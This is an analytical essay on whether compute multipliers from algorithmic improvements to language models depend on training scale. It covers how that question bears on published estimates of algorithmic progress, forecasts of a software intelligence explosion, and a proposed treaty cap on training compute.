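Loss curves from pre-training do not show how well a recipe for reinforcement learning will scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this phase in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, after an amount of training compute C by

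R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the starting score, and R_max is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises around that point.

The formula separates how fast a recipe's score improves with compute from how high it can eventually go. If two recipes share R_0, R_max and B, their compute multiplier is constant and equals the ratio of their C_mid values. If their ceilings (R_max) differ, the recipe with the lower ceiling can't match the other's best scores with any amount of compute.

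An example with invented numbers shows how the order of two recipes can change. Both start at 30 percent and have B = 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 60 percent and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 70 percent and a C_mid of 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 55% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 61% |

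The slow recipe needs twice as much compute to reach 40 percent, so its multiplier there is 0.5. The multiplier is 1 at 55 percent, about 3.7 at 59 percent, and undefined above 60 percent. A developer who stopped both runs at 1,000 GPU-hours and compared the scores would choose the wrong recipe.

Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes that looked better with little compute had lower performance ceilings. Many common choices, including how to normalize rewards and in what order to present problems, mainly changed how quickly performance approached its ceiling. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. That test covered only a factor of 2 in compute on one model, much less than the gap between the runs in a pre-training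 ladder and the final run.

The ceiling is hard to find until a run begins to approach it, because in the middle of the S-shaped curve the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, whatever the ceiling is. Microsoft AI reports log-linear improvement over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, but this trend gives little indication of where progress will stop.

Reinforcement learning can also change which pre-training recipe is best. Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate during pre-training to a tenth of its peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because this gave better results after reinforcement learning. A ladder that measured only pre-training loss could have led to a different choice.

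### Adopting what fades, rejecting what would grow

A developer can mistakenly adopt a change whose gain fades with scale, or reject one whose gain would have grown. The table gives invented multipliers for two changes on Microsoft AI's ladder, one falling as C^(−0.05) and the other rising as C^0.05, where C is the candidate budget.

| | 12 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers | 30 layers | Final run |
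|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading gain | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| Growing gain | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

The fading change beats the baseline on all four rungs and has a higher average than the other change, so a developer who ignored the trend would adopt it and reject the other. The two are nearly equal at the top rung. Only their slopes show that the fading change would waste about a quarter of the final run's compute, while the other would save more than a third of the compute the baseline needs. With errors of 5 percent on each rung, the 95 percent interval on a slope is about plus or minus 8 percent per tenfold increase in compute. The slopes here are 11 or 12 percent, so a developer would probably detect them with this ladder but could easily miss slopes half as steep.

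Results from the smallest models in Xin's study of scaled weight decay for Muon could have misled a developer. Someone who saw only the untuned gain might have adopted the method, while someone who saw only the tuned gain, about 3 percent, might have dropped it. There is weak evidence that the tuned gain grows with model size.

Developers may discover that they adopted a change whose gain shrinks with scale, because the change is part of every later run. If the final loss is worse than forecast, they have a reason to look for the cause. Rejecting a change whose gain grows with scale produces no such evidence. Nobody trains the large model that would have used the change, and the final run still matches its forecast because both are based on the old recipe.

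Requiring a gain at every rung makes this hidden mistake more common because it filters out changes that start below the baseline and overtake it later, such as the residual design that showed no benefit up to 320 million parameters. The surviving changes are a biased sample. If most of them have flat or falling multipliers, this may be because the procedure removed those with growing multipliers early.

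Developers could estimate how often they wrongly reject a change by retesting a random sample of rejected changes on a higher rung. One 30-layer run takes about 0.065 percent of the compute of MAI-Base-1's main phase, so 15 retests would take about 1 percent. It would make sense to add extra changes whose multiplier was below 1 but rising with scale.

### Forecasts made before the run

A forecast tests a method better when the developer publishes the forecast before the result is known. Otherwise outsiders can't tell how many other curves the developer tried, or whether the method changed after a failure. Marin, an open model-building project that began at Stanford University, publishes forecasts before its large runs.

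Xin applied the same idea on a very small scale by registering predictions and thresholds in advance. The experiment ruled out one prediction, that the best product of learning rate and weight decay would be ten times higher for the new method than for the old. With a different learning-rate schedule, the measured ratio contradicted all three registered predictions. The plan also included a fourth rung with 51 million active parameters, which Xin skipped for lack of compute. Readers rarely learn about such missing runs without a published plan.

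An accurate forecast of one run's loss doesn't confirm a multiplier, because it doesn't show how the old recipe would have done at the same scale. The forecast can also be less precise than it seems. If half of the loss is reducible and the scaling exponent is 0.1, a 1 percent error in the loss corresponds to an error of about 22 percent in compute, which is as large as many of the gains developers are trying to measure. A direct test needs a second large run with the old recipe, or at least a pair of runs much larger than those in the ladder, and developers seldom pay for either.

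### What to report with a multiplier

A reader can judge whether a multiplier is likely to hold in a larger run if its developer reports five things:

1. The range of compute covered, with the multiplier at every rung and a statement of whether the budgets are those of the old method or the new one.
2. How the developer tuned each method at each rung, including whether the best settings fell inside the range searched or came from a transfer rule.
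3. The slope of the multiplier with its interval, and the number of random seeds behind it.
4. The target metric, including the weights if it is an average, and any evidence that it predicts results after reinforcement learning.
5. The number of tokens per parameter on the ladder and in the planned run, along with how often each repeats its data.

For the steady gain of 20 percent in the earlier example, such a report might give a multiplier of 1.20 (95 percent interval 1.11 to 1.30) at a candidate budget of 4×10^21 FLOPs, with a slope of 0 ± 8 percent per tenfold increase in compute. It might also state that the developers tested four sizes with one seed each, tuned both methods at every size, and gave code half the weight in the loss. Finally, it might note that the test runs used 100 tokens per parameter, compared with 865 in the planned run.

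## How fast is algorithmic progress if multipliers depend on scale?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Part of the spread comes from what each estimate holds fixed. Some follow training runs as budgets grow, some compare recipes at one budget, and some fix a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. This choice would matter much less if multipliers didn't change with scale.

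### A regression on published models

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on past results. They gathered more than 400 language models that someone had tested on WikiText or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. About 231 came with enough information to use, and the main analysis kept at most three per paper. Their preferred formula is the Hoffmann law without the irreducible loss and with a steady improvement over time built in:

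L = A/(N·e^(a(Y − Y_0)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y − Y_0)))^β.

Y is the year of publication and Y_0 a reference year. The rates a and b describe how fast better methods increase the effective number of parameters and training tokens. With a = 0.5, a model published a year later performs as if it had 65 percent more parameters. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the preferred version of the formula, it doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions give a similar pooled rate, which amounts to a total gain of about 22,000-fold when extended from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years.

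Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also point out that the extrapolation ignores scale dependence. Some older tricks stop helping in large models, and some newer ones may do little for small models. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that today's methods could make a tiny model match a much larger one.

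The formula cannot represent a multiplier that grows with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and never improve their algorithms again. It argues that if the transformer's multiplier is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the regression would show a further tenfold improvement. In practice, the data also include models of different sizes from the same year, so the regression can attribute some of this gain to size. But budgets rose over time, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effects of size and date hard to separate.

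*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a deliberately extreme formula. Economists usually treat AI capability as A·T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and calculate A by dividing capability by compute. Suppose capability is instead min(A, T)·T, so that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. If A stays at 1,000 while T rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. The usual division then makes the algorithms appear ten times better, although they haven't changed. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues prove the usual formula wrong "conclusively", which is too strong for a result that rests on very small models and a long extrapolation.

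### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated a total multiplier from the gains of separate innovations. They combined results from their own scaling experiments, the calculated gain from correcting Kaplan's rule and a published estimate for mixtures of experts, then extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOPs. Because the total is a product, the last column gives shares of its logarithm.

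| Change | Multiplier | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the best split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent. The factor of 2.6 is roughly the product of the 1.33 measured for four refinements to the transformer and the 2 assumed for mixtures of experts. Gundlach and colleagues left out data selection and tokenizers because they considered the published estimates, up to 3 for data selection and 1.68 for tokenizers, too uncertain. Including both as scale-invariant gains would lower the scale-dependent share to about 74 percent.

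At 10^16 FLOPs, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20-fold. Under Moore's law, hardware becomes about 32 times more efficient in ten years. From 2012 to 2023, a 20-fold gain works out to about 31 percent a year, while a 3,360-fold gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year. Both rates come from the same list of inventions, but a developer who kept training at 10^16 FLOPs would have gained much less from them than one whose budget grew with the frontier.

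### The missing factor of 6.5

The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the scaling exponents and many small innovations could fill the gap. The published estimates for data and tokenizers multiply to about 5, nearly enough to fill it. However, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the tokenizer figure probably comes from applying an English-only tokenizer to text in many languages, a mistake that developers were not making. The essay also notes that the reconstruction omits methods for handling long contexts, which should have contributed something.

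The gap may not need an explanation, because both totals are so uncertain. Doubling every 14.3 months for nine years gives a gain of about 190, while doubling every 4.5 months gives about 17 million. The preferred version's median of 8.4 months gives about 7,400, only 2.2 times the reconstruction. The sensitivity test on the reconstruction gave a range of 485 to 35,860. A factor of 6.5 is therefore poor evidence that some large innovation is missing, and the rough agreement between the two totals does little to confirm either of them.

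The start dates also differ. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023 and give the rate as 2.83-fold a year, but eleven years at that rate would give about 93,000. Ho and colleagues started their extrapolation in 2014. Correcting the start date changes the yearly rates but not the factor of 6.5, because the baseline LSTM is the same in both years. Over nine years, a gain of 3,360 is 2.5-fold a year, and a gain of 22,000 is 3.0-fold.

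### The same models improve by 63 percent a year or not at all

The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the fixed older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. If the reference is a dense transformer instead, the multiplier stays at 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

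The 63 percent annual rate comes from the growth of compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. With their rounded exponents, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows as C^0.39 if C is the transformer's budget, or as C^0.28 if C is the LSTM's. Raising 4.1 to those powers gives growth of 73 or 48 percent a year. The published figure lies between these two rates, which differ by 25 percentage points only because they use different models' budgets.

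The zero depends on assuming that mixtures of experts have a constant multiplier of 2, which the evidence for current designs contradicts. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the multiplier of a fine-grained, sparse design grows as about C^0.10. The table shows the yearly rates with that growth.

| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth if the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant 2 | Yearly growth if it rises as C^0.10 |
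|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% | Roughly 90% |
| Dense transformer | 0% | About 15% |
| The same mixture-of-experts recipe | 0% | 0% |

With the slower growth that Krajewski and colleagues found, the gain over dense transformers would be about 9 percent a year instead of 15. The example includes no new inventions after the first year, so all the growth in the table comes from larger budgets.

Any of these reference algorithms can be appropriate, depending on the question. Comparing against an LSTM shows how far the field has moved from its starting point, while comparing against the recipe in current use shows whether researchers have found anything better since. Someone who expects next year's model to benefit from a new idea needs the second comparison, because a long record of 63 percent growth against LSTMs doesn't show whether the idea improves on the current recipe.

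### Developers choose how much compute to use

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) raises a separate problem with regressions on past models. The formula Ho and colleagues used implies that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. But some developers are ahead of others, and a developer probably decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests.

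Developers with better algorithms may use less data because they can lead the market with less. In that case, the models trained on the most data tend to have the worst algorithms, which makes extra data look less useful than it is. The regression then attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overstates algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression understates progress. In simulations built on the real dataset sizes and dates, Whitfill set true progress at 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 93 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and data use was −0.5, and 16.5 percent when it was +0.5. The exact values depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

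Whitfill compares two exponents to suggest that the real error may be large. Ho and colleagues estimated that loss falls with data as D^(−0.04), while Whitfill gives an exponent of about 0.37 for controlled experiments. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so, as a first guess, the regression overstates the rate ninefold.

A factor of nine is probably too large. The exponent of 0.28 published by Hoffmann and colleagues would make it seven. The regression also leaves out the irreducible loss, which lowers a fitted exponent even without selection bias. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as cutting progress by about a factor of ten, but it applies to the rate, which is in an exponent. A rate nine times lower would shrink the 22,000 to about 3, which is hard to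 believe because Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9 directly in very small models. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves.

### Why yearly rates differ so much

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

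score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can link models that nobody ever tested on the same questions. The researchers then ask how much less compute newer models need for the same capability.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their training compute over time.

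The table lists these alongside the other estimates. The range for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, and the rate at 10^16 FLOPs comes from the calculation above.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Training budgets | Reference | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed budget | 1.3 | 10^16 FLOPs | LSTM | Loss |
| Yearly recipes and text collections, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 10^19 FLOPs | GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText | Ten easy tests |
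| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.1 | Rising to 1.3×10^22 FLOPs | LSTM | Loss |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Rising with the date | Earlier language models | Loss |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2 to 50) | Those of released models | Earlier released models | 38 benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Falling with the date | First models to reach each score | Index of ten benchmarks |

The annual rate of 1.57 comes from the September 2026 experiment that paired recipes and text collections from different years. The rate is low partly because the experiment kept the budget fixed and partly because the oldest recipe it tested was already a transformer, so the largest scale-dependent change in the reconstruction had already happened. The experiment is also another example of overlapping gains, since the separate gains for data (12.0) and recipes (3.7) multiply to 44, but six years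 at 1.57 give a combined gain of only about 15.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort innovations by whether their benefits depend on compute, but they give no yearly rate of progress. They estimated a multiplier of 20 to 50 for the transformer from published machine translation results, so the estimate covers one task at one scale. They also trained small language models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention), all of which they class as independent of compute, had a combined multiplier of 3.48 at the smaller size but only 1.80 at the larger. The multiplier for multi-query attention, which they class as dependent on compute, rose from 0.67 to 0.93.

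Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and every model trained for only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs to converge. Still, the fall from 3.48 to 1.80 shows that a gain can be above 1 at every size tested without being constant. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents over a wider range of sizes, which is better evidence that refinements to the transformer help about as much at larger sizes.

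The benchmark-based rates count more kinds of improvement, including some gains from post-training and from text chosen or generated to suit the tests. They also usually leave out the compute used by any teacher model. Epoch AI's overview, whose author also worked on the 2024 regression, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The author finds that rate suspicious because it would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart and whose designs are not that different. The overview suggests better data and scale dependence as the main explanations.

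However, scale dependence can't explain MIRI's rates. At a fixed level of performance, two recipes have only one multiplier, so training an old recipe on a larger budget doesn't lower the compute needed to reach that level. Lowering it takes something new, such as better data, distillation from a stronger model or training a model to reason at length. Training a model to reason at length also shifts some compute from training to use, which a multiplier based on training compute doesn't count.

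If the multipliers of newer methods grew with scale, progress should be faster at higher scores. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows no such pattern across its twelve score levels. The yearly gain is 16-fold at the lowest level, about 30,000-fold at a score of 45 and 2.1-fold at 50, though the trend lines for the three highest levels are based on only two models each. The median gain is 16-fold and a weighted average is 57-fold. A commenter on the post objected that the result depended on two models widely seen as inefficient, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The post's guess for the coming year is a 20-fold gain, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

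The choice of threshold mattered as much in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent. That is about a threefold reduction per year at the lower threshold and more than 200,000-fold at the higher one, so neither could serve as a general rate for the field.

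### How to quote a multiplier

An estimate of algorithmic progress across the whole field needs a named reference algorithm, as well as the compute budget, metric and tested range that a developer should report for a single change. "Algorithms improved 3,360-fold" includes none of these. A usable version would be: "At a 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute to reach the same pre-training loss as current methods. The experiments stopped near 2×10^17 FLOPs, and plausible changes to the exponents give multipliers from 485 to 35,860."

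Where the data allow it, the curve is better than any single value. For the modern transformer over the LSTM, the rounded coefficients give

M ≈ 9.4×10^(−6) · C′^0.388,

where C′ is the transformer's budget. A reader can then work out that the multiplier is about 37 at 10^17 FLOPs and 3,600 at 1.3×10^22. Only the first of those budgets is within the range of the transformer runs.

Anyone quoting a yearly rate should also give its dates and say whether the compute budget was fixed. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, gives 31 percent a year from 2012 to 2023 at a constant 10^16 FLOPs, or 2.1-fold a year for a developer whose budget rose to 1.3×10^22 FLOPs.

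## What does scale dependence imply for AI forecasts and for limits on training compute?

Many forecasts treat training compute and algorithmic progress as separate trends, so a forecaster can hold compute fixed and assume that efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate. If multipliers grow with compute, part of that improvement comes from increases in training compute and would end when compute stops increasing. This affects disputes over what a shortage of chips or electricity would do to progress, whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware, and how long a legal limit on training runs would remain effective.

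### If compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their argument assumes that most past gains came from methods whose multipliers grew with compute, and that most future gains will too. They add that small compute budgets make such methods harder to find.

James Tillman estimated the slowdown in an August 2026 article for Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with growing budgets, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOPs, doubling about every 13 months. The paper's current figures cover 2012 to 2023 and give doubling times of about 11 months with growing budgets and 31 months at a constant 10^16 FLOPs.

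Even the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, and Tillman notes that the doubling time would be far longer without that switch. But better data can also raise efficiency at a fixed budget. In the experiment that paired recipes and text collections from different years, efficiency at 10^19 FLOPs doubled about every 18 months between 2019 and 2025, even though every recipe used a transformer. Epoch AI points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

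The comparison is also weak because its constant budgets are very small. If a developer had had 1.3×10^22 FLOPs in 2012 and never got more, its methods would still have improved 3,360-fold by 2023, as much as the frontier's, because the multiplier depends on the final budget and not on how the budget grew. The historical record shows that the period's inventions helped little at small scale, but not that invention slows down when a large budget stops growing.

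Tillman himself gives a reason why scale dependence could raise a forecast of progress at constant compute. He pictures each level of compute as opening a new pool of improvements, which researchers gradually use up. If compute stopped growing just after a new pool had opened, most of its improvements would remain unused, and nobody could estimate their number from earlier pools. This picture fits Epoch AI's claim that training on human feedback and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with models like GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

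The newest pool could also be small, and no more pools would open while compute stayed fixed. Scale dependence therefore makes a better case for an eventual slowdown than for an immediate one.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion would be a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without additional chips. AI systems would improve the algorithms, making automated researchers cheaper or more capable, which would speed up the next improvement. But ideas also get harder to find, which works against this acceleration.

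Economists describe the balance with a returns parameter, r. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r at 1.07. It adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must rise fast enough, and finds that this is more likely to hold than the first. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden are more confident. They think an explosion would probably (about 60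 percent) compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but they give only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They mostly measured efficiency while training budgets were rising, so their estimates may be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts this objection, although it defends an explosion against other objections. If algorithmic progress were half as fast at constant training compute, r would halve, which the article says could "very plausibly block" an explosion. The table applies that halving to three estimates of r that Tadepalli lists.

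| Estimate | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | r halved | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.83 |
| Davidson and Houlden, from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.6 | 1.59 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from language models | 1.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

All three fall below the threshold. The halving may be too large for Tadepalli, whose main input is the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed test score, rather than to train it. But if much of that fall came from distilling ever larger models, it also depends on growing training budgets.

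*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which uses a different calculation, is exposed to the same problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three quantities and asks whether the product exceeds 1:

1. The return to research, which it sets at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year.
2. The increase in research productivity from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark scale.
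3. The rise in that index from better algorithms, about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. A rough estimate from engineers' reported productivity puts it at 9 percent, though the figure seems to be rising. If efficiency grew only half as fast at constant compute, the threshold would be 31 percent. The 6.5 is also uncertain because it relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more compute does, which doesn't hold when progress depends on scale.

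Another correction would raise r. Epoch AI's overview puts current progress in software, including data and post-training, at about 10-fold a year instead of threefold. If the growth rate of research effort is unchanged, that would multiply r by ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and cancel the halving almost exactly. The overview concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author used to think, but that compute bottlenecks don't rule it out. AI researchers might get around the bottlenecks by finding methods that scale very well even if they look poor in small tests, or by finding many scale-invariant gains. The author suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. Better data or training environments might also be enough, but he doesn't know how far they could go. People who expect an explosion can reply that a vast workforce of AI researchers would search far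 more thoroughly than people have.

### Many experiments or large ones?

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs compute-heavy experiments. These could be many small experiments or a few very large ones. AI researchers could do much more about a shortage of small experiments than a shortage of large ones, by choosing and designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early, and using more efficient algorithms to fit more of them on the same chips.

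The history of published innovations suggests that small experiments are enough to develop many of them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOPs, and those for FlashAttention took 6×10^20. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they produce the same result more efficiently and can be tested in a few training steps. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

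These totals understate the compute the research used. Barnett counted only what each paper reported, which leaves out failed attempts and most later checks at larger scale. He also counted every innovation equally, while in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues two changes, the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, produced most of the gain. The transformer took little compute to discover, but the correction would have been hard to find between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, where it saves little. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total also rose 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOPs by 2028.

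Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used wages, chip prices and spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute, while below 1 the shortage eventually holds research back however much labour there is. Their estimate depended on whether they took the size of experiments into account. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured research compute in FLOPs, but indistinguishable from zero when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

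They define the number of near-frontier experiments as

x · (research compute / training compute of the frontier model),

where x is the saving from using smaller runs. If results carry over reliably from runs a thousand times smaller, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they make the experiments and the frontier model cheaper in the same proportion. Scale-dependent multipliers reduce x, since a developer needs larger runs to see which way a gain is heading. AI researchers could get around the bottleneck by becoming better than people at extrapolating from small runs, which would raise x.

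The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took only 10 percent. The two sources may define research and training differently, but their ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of 27.

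A low elasticity would still allow a burst of progress. In the usual formula, if labour and experiments start out equally important, unlimited labour can double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by 16 at an elasticity of 0.8. Scale dependence could end such a burst in another way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case where AI speeds up only one of two parts of training. If both parts initially need the same resources, reducing one part's needs to zero only doubles overall efficiency. AI systems may quickly improve whatever can be tested with little compute, such as the code that runs on chips, and then have to wait for large runs to test everything else.

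### A cap of 10^24 FLOPs

Tillman discusses a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs. The draft notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a fixed cap would allow better models every year. It therefore proposes restricting algorithmic research as well, which it acknowledges is controversial. Tillman replies that if most of this decline depended on growing compute budgets, the cap would remain effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

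The table shows how long it would be before a run at the cap could match a current frontier run of 5×10^26 FLOPs, at four rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Where the rate comes from | Equivalent of a capped run after 5 years (FLOPs) | Years to match 5×10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The draft treaty | 2.4×10^26 | 6 |
| 1.9-fold | 13-month doubling at 10^18 FLOPs | 2.5×10^25 | 10 |
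| 1.57-fold | Yearly recipes and text collections at 10^19 FLOPs | 9.5×10^24 | 14 |
| 1.31-fold | Current figures of Gundlach and colleagues at 10^16 FLOPs | 3.9×10^24 | 23 |

The slower rates all come from budgets at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap of 10^24 FLOPs. That cap is 77 times the frontier budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023, so it would not have held back any of the progress they reconstruct. Its effect on future progress depends on how much of each new method's gain is available below it. If a new method's multiplier is 10 at 5×10^26 FLOPs and grows as C^0.2, where C is the new method's budget, its multiplier at the cap is 2.9, while a scale-invariant method would keep the full 10.

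Developers could also improve capped models in ways that a limit on training compute doesn't cover. They could distill from a larger model trained before the cap took effect, or let a model think for longer when it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost much more to run. Another gain of that size would shorten the time the cap stays effective by two years at the threefold rate and by more than eight years at the slowest rate in the table.

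A cap on each run would also let researchers do as many experiments of up to 10^24 FLOPs as they could afford, and runs of that size would be enough for most innovations like those in Barnett's catalogue. Barnett thinks even strict limits on total research compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves. The cap would mainly keep researchers from finding improvements that appear only in larger runs. Scale dependence is therefore a good reason to doubt the threefold rate, but a weak reason to expect that a cap could work without any oversight of research.

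### Slowing algorithms while compute grows

The opposite policy would let training runs grow but slow algorithmic research. Tillman gives the example of *AI 2040*, a plan in which the largest runs increase from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^32 by 2035. He doubts it would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements harder to miss. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, he argues, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's training scale that someone would soon notice.

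Suppose a method has a multiplier of 1.1 at 10^26 FLOPs, a gain small enough to get lost in noise or tuning errors. If the multiplier grows with training compute as C^0.1, it reaches 4.4 at 10^32 FLOPs. This increase comes from scale alone, so a ban on new research wouldn't prevent it.

However, someone still has to try the method in a large run, and developers seldom train large models just to compare methods. A regulator could watch a few very large runs much more easily than thousands of small experiments. Some current advantages, including those from strict data filtering, would also shrink as budgets grew. If regulators had to approve the recipe for each large run, the plan could delay the adoption of new methods, but it probably couldn't keep researchers from discovering them.

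### Large and small developers

If multipliers grow with compute, the same published method helps a large developer more than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited developers with large budgets. In their reconstruction, the total gain up to 2023 was about 170 times as large at the frontier as at 10^16 FLOPs.

The difference is smaller for current methods. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, the multiplier for a fine-grained mixture of experts is only 2.5 times as large at 10^24 FLOPs as at 10^20. Small developers also gain more from careful data selection, and from distillation if they can use a good teacher model that someone else has trained.

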